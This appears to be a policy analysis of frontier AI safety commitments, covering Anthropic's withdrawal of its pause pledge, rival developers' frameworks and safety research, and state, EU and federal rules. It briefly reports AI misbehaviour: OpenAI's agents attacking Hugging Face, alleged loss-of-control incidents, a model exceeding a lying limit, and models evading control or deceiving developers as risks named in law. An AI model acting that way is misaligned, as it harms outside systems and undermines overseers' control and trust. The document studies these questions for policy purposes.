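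It is unclear whether Anthropic must now delay anything under Appendix A. The company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. The promise that applies when Anthropic is in the lead depends partly on how far behind OpenAI is. OpenAI's target date for an AI system that can do research is March 2028, 16 months after Anthropic's announcement. That gap doesn't establish a clear lead, because OpenAI's target describes a different milestone and Anthropic cannot see what OpenAI has built but not released.

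The promise that applies when competitors have strong safety measures seems further from taking effect, because it requires evidence about every close competitor. A single company, such as xAI, which received an F in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, could prevent it from applying.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave the fullest defence of the change. According to GovAI's summary, part of his case was that the old rules had put pressure on Anthropic to find no dangerous capabilities. He also described how much work ASL-3 had taken, and claimed that no one can yet reach the highest of RAND's security levels. He did not expect regulation strong enough to make every company take the same precautions. He acknowledged that moving away from the implied promise to pause was the biggest change in the new version.

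GovAI's researchers began with a rather negative view of the new policy but became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could have kept its commitment and paused when necessary, which it believed would have left it unable to do useful safety research. It could have kept the commitment and relied on the footnote, which would have tempted it to understate the risk its models added. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought a company should not maintain a commitment it does not intend to follow.

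Oliver Habryka of LessWrong and Zvi Mowshowitz both accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanked the company for announcing in advance that it would not keep its word, but argued that people had relied on its promises and that breaking them would still make it harder for other companies and governments to trust Anthropic and to reach agreements with each other.

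The footnote is Anthropic's best answer to this charge. Anthropic's promise had been conditional since October 2024, so anyone who read the whole policy could have known that competition might weaken it. But GovAI points out that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct people who believed it. Anthropic also did not use the footnote. It removed the rule even though, by its own account, no rival had yet created the situation that would justify an exception. The charge is therefore largely fair, even if the new policy is more honest.

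A broken promise may also change what rivals do. In the trust example based on Askell and colleagues' work, a company is careful only if it thinks its competitor is likely enough to be careful too. Anthropic's public promise to pause was one of the few signs of such care that OpenAI or Google DeepMind could observe. GovAI argues that if Anthropic had paused because it thought the danger was too great, the sacrifice would have made its warning credible and might have pushed governments to act. A Risk Report with the same warning is unlikely to have that effect if the company then releases the model.

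In his second post on the policy, Mowshowitz treats it as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that if Anthropic, while ahead, does not meet the standards it recommends to everyone, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

Anthropic has met at least one of its non-binding goals early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* sets the goal of building an automated internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The company was only moderately confident of achieving this by January 2027, but declared it complete in October 2026, after comparing the system with outsiders' attempts to beat its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. GovAI's objection still applies, because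 Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

### Did rivals follow?

In March 2026, GovAI hoped that other companies would adopt Risk Reports and roadmaps, but feared that they would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. Many of these companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so they might also follow Anthropic in weakening them.

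The Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers weakened their pledges to pause. This is strong evidence that such pledges do not last, but weak evidence that one company's retreat caused another's. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta wrote their competitor clauses in early 2025, a year before Anthropic dropped its pledge. Anthropic's 2024 footnote is more likely to have influenced them than its 2026 decision, but the only evidence for that influence is the order of events and some similar wording.

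Rivals' revisions after February 2026 are a better test. Google DeepMind and Meta both published new versions of their frameworks in April, within about nine weeks of Anthropic's version 3.0, so both had probably started drafting before they saw it. Meta's new version added loss of control to the risks it covers, which makes it hard to call simply a retreat. xAI had not changed its framework by June.

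OpenAI's revision will be more informative. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, six months after Anthropic's decision, so it had time to consider that decision. But it also had other urgent reasons to revise the framework, including its agents' attack on Hugging Face and a model close to its critical threshold for hacking. If the new text drops a condition for halting development and cites competition as the reason, the case that Anthropic's retreat spread will be much stronger.

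There is equally little evidence that rivals copied what Anthropic offered in exchange, which was a regular Risk Report and a public roadmap. GovAI wrote in March that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to go ahead in as structured a way as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports, and no competitor is known to have adopted Anthropic's model since. Competitors may still publish similar reports, but probably because California and the European Union already expect developers to provide much of the same information, rather than because of Anthropic's example.

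In late 2026 the companies acted more cautiously than they had promised. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company would use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models.

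Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to research more capable ones, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit. He stressed that no security incident had prompted the training delay, whereas incidents had prompted OpenAI's pause in September.

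Anthropic therefore accepted a costly delay nine months after it gave up its commitment to pause. Later the same day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay that proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz describes no new delay at OpenAI in response. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind postpones a training run in early 2027 without an accident of its own, that will be better evidence than the essay that it is matching Anthropic.

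Anthropic went public on 19 November. Its market value was $2 trillion on the first day of trading and has since fallen to about $1.3 trillion. Amodei described the delays as costly, and shareholders may press him to shorten the next one. He presented the current delay as the company's own choice, so its executives can also decide when to end it.

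## Do rivals free-ride on the developer that does most?

Rivals use other developers' safety research, but there is little evidence that they do less of their own because of it. The best-documented shortfall is at OpenAI, which withheld computing power it had promised to a safety team. The people who described the shortfall blamed causes inside the company. Developers do not publish the figures that could settle the question, especially how much each spends on safety.

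"Free-riding" can mean that a rival uses the leader's published work, treats the leader's efforts as an excuse, cuts its own spending, or loses its most safety-minded staff to the leader. Only some of these make the rival do less safety work than it otherwise would.

### Reusing published research

The clearest case of reuse is in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In October 2023 Anthropic published results from sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that split a model's internal activity into parts people can understand. Another group had described a similar method a few weeks earlier. By the following summer OpenAI had applied the technique to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind had released a large free collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models. Neither company was free-riding, because both spent their own money developing the idea further.

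Anthropic has also borrowed from other developers. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, published a way to train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Anthropic and its competitors all used this method, which became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, to build their chatbots. It made the models better behaved and much easier to sell.

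xAI is closer to a free rider. The Future of Life Institute counts no technical safety papers from the company between 2023 and May 2026. Yet xAI could set its numerical limit on lying because the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI had already built the MASK honesty test. Here the outside work probably made xAI's stated standard stricter than it would have been, even though one of its models later exceeded the limit.

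Reuse can lower the total risk even when the rival spends less. Suppose a company would have spent $10 million on a filter that stops 80 percent of dangerous requests. The leader publishes a better design, and the company copies it for $4 million and stops 95 percent. Its safety spending has fallen by more than half, but only a quarter as many dangerous requests get through. The cost is that one fewer company is looking for a better method. (The numbers are invented.)

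Accusations of copying can also rest on loose comparisons. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke notes that critics might call some of OpenAI's safety work derivative of Anthropic's, and gives two examples, the companies' safety frameworks and the pairing of OpenAI's Aardvark with Anthropic's Petri. But Aardvark looks for security flaws in software, whereas Petri tests how AI models behave.

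OpenAI also gives away some of its safety work. It told the Future of Life Institute that it was releasing its tests of whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. Researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic also jointly mentor newcomers in MATS, a training programme for safety research.

### Using other companies as an excuse

Companies have written competitor clauses that let them do less when a rival is careless. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute considered this a weakness common to all the developers. A company could also argue that it need not do more because Anthropic is already handling the problem, but companies have not put that excuse in writing.

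Relaxing when a rival relaxes is a positive slope in the two-developer example, whereas free-riding requires a negative one.

Meta doesn't appear to have been free-riding either when it weakened its safety framework in April 2026. Staff were originally to stop developing a model that reached the critical level of risk, but are now to develop it with mitigations. For models at the next level down, "do not release" became "deploy with mitigations". Meta made these changes two months after Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause, so it was not responding to stricter commitments from Anthropic.

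A careless company might still benefit from the reputation that a careful one gives the industry, but Anthropic offers little reassurance because it keeps warning that AI is dangerous and publishing evidence that its own models can be. Companies mostly vouch for themselves, and the Future of Life Institute found that executives at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI reassured the public in ways that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. Its reviewers criticised the Chinese developers for deferring to their government's guidance, so those companies rely more on a regulator than on a competitor.

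### OpenAI's missing computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It assigned the work to a new Superalignment team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received close to that amount. His half-dozen anonymous sources said the team got a far smaller share of a budget that the company reassessed every quarter, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips.

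The promise was also vague. One source said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little until the middle of 2026 without breaking the promise. OpenAI disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members, in May 2024.

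Kahn's sources gave two main explanations for the shortage. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five sources said that the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire Sam Altman and the staff forced Altman's return. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough standing to win arguments about chips. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the start, which would mean that the boardroom fight explains less of it.

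None of these explanations involves Anthropic's safety work. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, while the team was short of chips. Its executives would also have had less reason to publish it if they had thought Anthropic was solving the problem for them. Anthropic's sales of Claude may have mattered more than its safety work, because a company that competes for customers needs its chips for products.

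It is unclear whether OpenAI did less safety research after the team ended. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division so that they would not work in isolation. But people kept leaving, and Fortune (2024) named eight more who had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman.

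OpenAI's own commercial ambitions could also explain any later cut. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI's 2024 tax filing left the word "safely" out of its mission statement. ITPro reported that in November 2026 California's attorney general alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and that 80 incidents showed a loss of control.

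In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring would add about 20 percent to its computing needs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure isn't comparable with the 2023 promise, which concerned research. In a statement quoted by PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI explained that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause at the time, though it disclosed a pause in some of its riskier training later that month. OpenAI was therefore responding to its own problems, and didn't wait for Anthropic, the usual safety leader, to act first.

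### Counting safety papers

Published papers are the closest thing to a yearly record of safety effort. The Future of Life Institute counts technical work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from models acting against their developers' intentions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
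| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only one of three comparisons shows the pattern we would expect from free-riding, in which rivals publish less as Anthropic publishes more. Between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's paper count rose by nine, while the combined count of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta fell by nine. Between 2023 and 2024, both counts rose, Anthropic's by four and the other three companies' by thirteen. In the first five months of 2026, those three published 15 papers, at nearly twice their 2025 monthly rate, while Anthropic's rate hardly changed.

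The numbers are small, and one paper may represent far more work than another. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch compiled the list up to July 2025 and the institute's staff have extended it since, so some of the changes in 2025 and 2026 may come from different judgements about what to include.

Google DeepMind's count fell two years in a row, which makes it the best candidate for a gradual cut in safety research. But Finke writes that safety researchers he knows there find it harder to get resources or permission to publish, though this is second-hand testimony from a few people. If permission is the obstacle, the company could be doing as much research as before and publishing less of it.

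Finke measured the share of each company's published research that concerns safety. He had an AI model sort 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles. The safety share had risen at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind, but had clearly fallen at Anthropic. The rivals appeared to be catching up, but commenters pointed out that the count had missed many safety posts that Anthropic puts on a separate website. They added that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so the published share is a poor guide to how staff spend their time. Finke himself doubted that he had measured what he wanted to know.

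The counts for xAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral were zero throughout, so there is no fall to explain. Each company may have relied on other companies' work from the beginning, or may not have cared about these risks. We can't call them free riders without knowing what they would have done without Anthropic.

### The missing spending figures

No public data series compares what developers spend on safety from year to year. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies returned the survey, but only Zhipu gave a number. It reported "10+" staff, who work on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their sizes.

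Outsiders can estimate a developer's total computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute, does so for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Its estimates combine the computing power used for research, training and running finished models, so they don't include a separate figure for safety.

Grants to outside researchers are easier to see than internal safety spending. A Google DeepMind fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, and OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. These amounts are probably a very small part of what either company spends on safety, and a company could increase its grants while cutting its internal safety budget.

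A proper test would need figures for each company's safety staff, computing power and spending over several years. The companies would also have to agree on what counts as safety. For example, the extra computing power for OpenAI's monitoring protects both the public and OpenAI itself from the company's agents, so it could reasonably be classed as either safety or ordinary operations. With those figures, researchers could check whether rivals' budgets fell after the leader's rose. Showing that the leader's increase caused the fall would still take internal records or testimony about how executives set the budgets.

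### When safety staff leave for the leader

A company's safety effort depends partly on employees who argue for it. Kahn's account of the Superalignment team shows how much one such person can matter. If many of these employees move to Anthropic, the companies they leave may face less pressure from their own staff to work on safety.

Amodei and Anthropic's other founders came from OpenAI, and Leike joined Anthropic after he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. But Leike had already lost the argument about chips before he left, so his departure cannot have caused the shortage. Not all safety researchers who leave OpenAI go to Anthropic, either. Sutskever founded his own company, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who told Vox that he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, did not join a rival developer.

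Anthropic's existence could still have made it easier for safety-minded employees at a rival to resign than to stay and push for safety there. It could also have strengthened those who stayed, because an employee with another offer can bargain, and Amodei says that competitors become more interested in a practice once they lose recruits over it. Which effect is larger depends on whether the rival's executives want to keep these employees, since executives who see them as an obstacle may be glad when they leave.

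Departures put more pressure on a company when those who leave can explain why. Kahn reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company would change it. When Leike did criticise OpenAI in public, Altman and Greg Brockman replied within days that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They promised rigorous testing but did not restore the team.

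### Opposition to the leader

Some officials and competitors reject Anthropic's safety claims. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of fear-mongering to achieve regulatory capture, which means getting rules written in its own favour. The next month Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to automate much of a cyberattack. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded that people who wanted regulatory capture were using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence.

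A company that opposes the leader in this way is not free-riding. A free rider wants the leader to carry on, whereas LeCun thought Anthropic's warnings were harmful.

The accusation has some economic logic. If a law requires safeguards that Anthropic already has, its competitors bear most of the new cost. A company that publishes its models' weights would suffer most, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. But a company can profit from a rule and still be right about the danger. The claim that Anthropic invents the risks it warns about became harder to defend in June 2026, when the US government ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds.

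Opposition may discourage a rival from matching the leader's safety work. Executives who have seen officials attack Anthropic and seen it lose its Pentagon contract have a reason to avoid publicizing their own safety work. Meta nonetheless added loss of control to its framework five months after LeCun's complaint, by which time he had left the company.

### Does the safety leader speed up the race?

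Anthropic has to build frontier models to lead in the way it wants, and each new model gives its competitors a reason to hurry. At least two of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. On this view, the developer with the best safety record may still make the others less careful.

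The two-developer example can include this effect. With a slope of 0.5, the rival ended up adding 0.67 units of safety effort after the leader added one. Suppose the leader's new model also makes the rival rush, which cuts the rival's safety effort by 0.8 units. The rival then does 0.13 units less than before, even though it responded to the leader's safety work as a race to the top predicts. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either effect.

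Critics trace the problem back to before Anthropic existed. Amodei helped lead work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and according to the journalist Karen Hao, DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. Yet the much larger rush came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Anthropic's products did not start that rush, since the company was holding back Claude at the time, but this restraint did not prevent it either.

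By 2026 Anthropic was a commercial leader, so it probably affected its competitors more than before. But even without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still have been competing with each other, which supports Holden Karnofsky's view that Anthropic's withdrawal would make little difference to the pace of AI development.

Organizations without frontier models have influenced developers' safety practices, so Anthropic's defenders go too far when they reply that a company without such models would have no influence. METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks, and the British government persuaded six companies to publish safety policies in 2023. xAI took its limit on lying from a test that outsiders had built.

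A developer with frontier models can do things that METR and governments cannot. Anthropic could show that a company can run costly classifiers and still win customers, and it could withhold Mythos only because it had built it. It can also compete with OpenAI for researchers who want to work on the most capable systems. A developer needs to be near the frontier to have this kind of influence, but not necessarily ahead of everyone else. The objection is therefore strongest when Anthropic tries to extend its lead, because doing so puts more pressure on rivals but may add little to its influence over their safety work.

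## Do voluntary frameworks bring binding rules closer or delay them?

Voluntary frameworks probably made it easier for California to pass the first American law on frontier AI, but the law requires little more than the leading companies already claimed to do. The case that pledges delay binding rules is stronger at the federal level, where the White House chose a voluntary accord in September 2026 while state officials were asking for regulation.

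If a legislature turns one of Anthropic's safety practices into a rule, Meta has to follow the rule whether or not it cares what Anthropic does. Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that the principles behind its RSP and similar voluntary standards had helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice.

### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's main duties fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, comply with it and review it every year.

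The analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. Several closely resemble what companies were already doing.

| The developer must describe how it… | Earlier company practice |
|---|---|
| sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities | Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared had them |
| applies safeguards according to its test results | The if-then commitments in Anthropic's first RSP |
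| protects unreleased model weights | Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard |
| uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards | OpenAI's use of outside testers for GPT-4 |
| makes sure that staff carry out the framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |

The law sets no standard for any of these. A developer must explain its thresholds but may set them as high as it likes, and the law doesn't stop it from releasing a dangerous model. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

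SB 53 is stricter in one respect than several companies' own policies. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition leaves out information that people could easily find elsewhere, but only if the other source isn't a foundation model. Anthropic's first RSP had the same exclusion. Under SB 53, a developer therefore can't use a rival's dangerous chatbot to argue that its own model poses no catastrophic risk, though it can still put a competitor clause in its framework.

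### Where the California rules came from

The committee names three inspirations for SB 53: an earlier Californian bill called SB 1047, the EU's AI Act, and a report that Newsom commissioned from academics and policy experts. It does not list any company's framework. Three advocacy groups, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53.

The frameworks still seem to have helped bring binding rules closer. The California Legislature's analysis *SB 53* (2025) reproduces a letter in which Anthropic argued that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as examples. The analysis also contains a letter from three trade groups that would support the bill only with changes. They objected to the revenue threshold, the penalties, the reporting deadlines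 and the risk to trade secrets, but not to the idea of publishing a framework. Twelve companies had already published one, so it would have been hard to call the idea unworkable.

But existing practice may also have limited what SB 53 could require. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 began as a milder bill, and the legislature then weakened it further.

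| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 before the last amendments | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Models costing over $100 million to train | Revenue over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties |
| Independent audits | Yes | From 2030 | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |

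Anthropic's letter praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the earlier bill. A safety leader can show lawmakers that its own practice is affordable, but it has less reason to support a rule that would raise its costs too.

Anthropic also warned that without SB 53, companies might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". Five months later, with the law in force, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The law did not prevent this, because a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

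### New York, the European Union and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act has a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's SB 53, the immediate model for the final text. It requires large developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) reports that developers must register from November 2026 and that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

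The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Signing it is voluntary, but the code is a way to comply with the AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign. Its safety and security chapter requires developers of the most powerful models to write a framework, define risk levels by what a model can do, and go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. They must usually bring in independent evaluators too. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine a company that breaks the act up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

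The code's requirement to stop if risk is unacceptable resembles Anthropic's first RSP and the Seoul commitments. But the European Parliament had voted for duties on the developers of large general-purpose models in June 2023, three months before the first RSP. Company frameworks could have shaped the details of the code, but the EU did not get the idea of regulating these models from them.

The code also covers harmful manipulation, a risk close to the persuasion category that OpenAI removed from its framework three months before the code appeared. Rivals' examples did not lead OpenAI to keep tracking this danger under its own policy, but it has to assess the danger because it signed the code.

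Illinois has added the audit requirement that California dropped. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed to delay audits until 2030 because there were few qualified AI auditors. Audits could do more than published frameworks to make rivals match a leader's actual safety practices, because an outsider would check whether each company follows its own framework.

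### The argument that pledges hold off regulation

Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks voluntary pledges have mostly helped companies avoid regulation. He argues that the leading developers, including Anthropic, told politicians to trust them to regulate themselves. In his view, they should have asked the government to turn their promises into law. On this view, the safety leader does particular harm because its promises are the most believable.

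In "Self-Regulation and Social Welfare" (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett model companies that voluntarily cut pollution to stop the public from campaigning for a law. Campaigning takes time and money, since people have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. If companies do enough on their own, the extra benefit of a law no longer justifies the effort.

Suppose a law would bring 10 units of safety, each worth 10 to the public, and campaigning for it would cost the public *K*. If companies already provide *v* units, the law would add safety worth 10(10 − *v*), so the public campaigns only if that is greater than *K*. When *K* is 30, companies can prevent the law by providing 7 units, which saves them the cost of the last 3. The public is no worse off than if it had campaigned, because 7 units without a campaign are worth 70, the same as 10 units minus the cost of the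 campaign. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett find conditions under which this kind of self-regulation leaves both companies and the public better off.

Two of the assumptions behind that optimistic result are doubtful for AI. The first is that the public can see how much safety it is getting, which is difficult when most frameworks are vaguely worded. The second is that companies will keep their promises after the campaigning stops. If *v* later falls from 7 to 4, the public has to pay for another campaign.

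A framework can also reduce *K*, because legislators can adapt an existing document and companies can't easily claim that the rule is impossible to follow. If *K* falls from 30 to 20, 7 units of voluntary safety are no longer enough to prevent a law. Whether frameworks delay regulation depends on which effect is larger, and that can differ between legislatures.

In California, voluntary frameworks probably did more to bring binding rules closer than to delay them. The best place to look for evidence of delay is Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, but his message, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes it, does not mention the companies' pledges. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and within a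 year he had signed a narrower law.

### What the companies lobbied for

If voluntary frameworks led companies to accept binding ones, we would expect the developers that had frameworks to have supported SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection names only one frontier developer, Anthropic, as a supporter of the bill.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that Congress should deal with the matter. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or an agreement with the federal government's testing body. By December it supported New York's amended law, though it still preferred a federal one. Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Both belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, one of the three trade groups that asked for changes to SB 53. Google signed the EU code despite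 complaining that it could slow innovation, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

Some of the same people and companies have spent heavily on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that had more than $100 million and campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

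Anthropic has a commercial reason for its position, and it wrote in its letter that the law would create "a level playing field". But OpenAI and Google had frameworks too, so SB 53 would have added little burden if they meant to keep following them. Publishing a framework evidently did not make them want a law requiring one, and their reluctance suggests that they valued the freedom to change or abandon their policies later.

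### The White House accord

Federal policy fits Tegmark's argument better. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and a bipartisan group of other attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

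The accord is one page long. The companies promised four layers of control:

- *Internal controls* that monitor what models can do, and stop them from hacking other systems.
- *An internal team* that checks whether those controls work.
- *An outside auditor or evaluator* that assesses them independently.
- *A committee of the board* that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

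Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and, to a large extent, its own tests. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a lighter approach than Trump's June order for a voluntary scheme in which the government would examine frontier models before release.

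The accord probably did not stop a federal law that was about to pass. Trump had already signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*), so his opposition to such laws did not depend on the companies' promises. But the accord gave the administration something to offer in place of regulation. At the signing, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

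A voluntary accord could also become a first draft of a law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", though they set no date or condition for doing so.

Nine weeks after the signing, the companies had agreed on a timetable. At a meeting on 3 December, the six agreed to set up the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI at about the same time. The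 companies' timetable is three years ahead of the date from which California had planned to require audits, but nobody has said what the auditors must check or publish.

The accord also committed Meta and xAI to the same promises as Anthropic, which Anthropic's example had not done in three years. It will be hard to judge whether they keep those promises if their auditors' reports stay private.

### Legal deadlines and recent frameworks

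California has required developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, so American frameworks published since then are poor evidence that developers influence their rivals. Legal deadlines may have mattered even earlier. xAI published its final framework in August 2025, the month the EU's duties for models like xAI's began.

SB 53 may also explain why Meta added loss of control to its framework in April 2026, after Anthropic had covered such risks for years. The law already listed a model evading the control of its developer or user as one of three routes to catastrophe, so a framework that ignored this danger would have been hard to defend.

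Mistral, an apparent counterexample, signed the EU code but had published no framework by June 2026. It may have written one that the public cannot see, because the code mainly requires companies to give their frameworks to EU officials and asks them to publish a summary only where that would help to reduce risk.

From now on, the best evidence of rivalry will be companies copying each other's provisions that go beyond what the law requires, such as Anthropic's public Risk Reports.

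### Does liability lead to vaguer promises?

In California, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature. Outsiders could already tell more easily when a company broke a precise promise, such as xAI's limit on lying, than a vague one. Now that being caught can also bring a penalty, a vague framework is legally safest, especially since the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

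The $1 million penalty is too small to have much influence. It is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the rule covers. But a finding that the company broke the law could do far more damage to its reputation, or help people who want to sue it.

A company can also keep its legal duties separate from its voluntary goals. Anthropic addresses the transparency laws partly through its Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps its non-binding goals in its roadmap. This may let it publish more ambitious goals than it would if missing them carried a penalty. Missing one of these goals has no legal consequence under SB 53 unless the same promise appears in the compliance framework. Since Anthropic gave other reasons for rewriting its policy, we can't tell how much the new liability influenced the change.

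No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026, making two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The amendments to SB 53 may be part of the reason. Under the final text, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and nobody is reported to have been hurt. An incident in which a model deceives its developer counts only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

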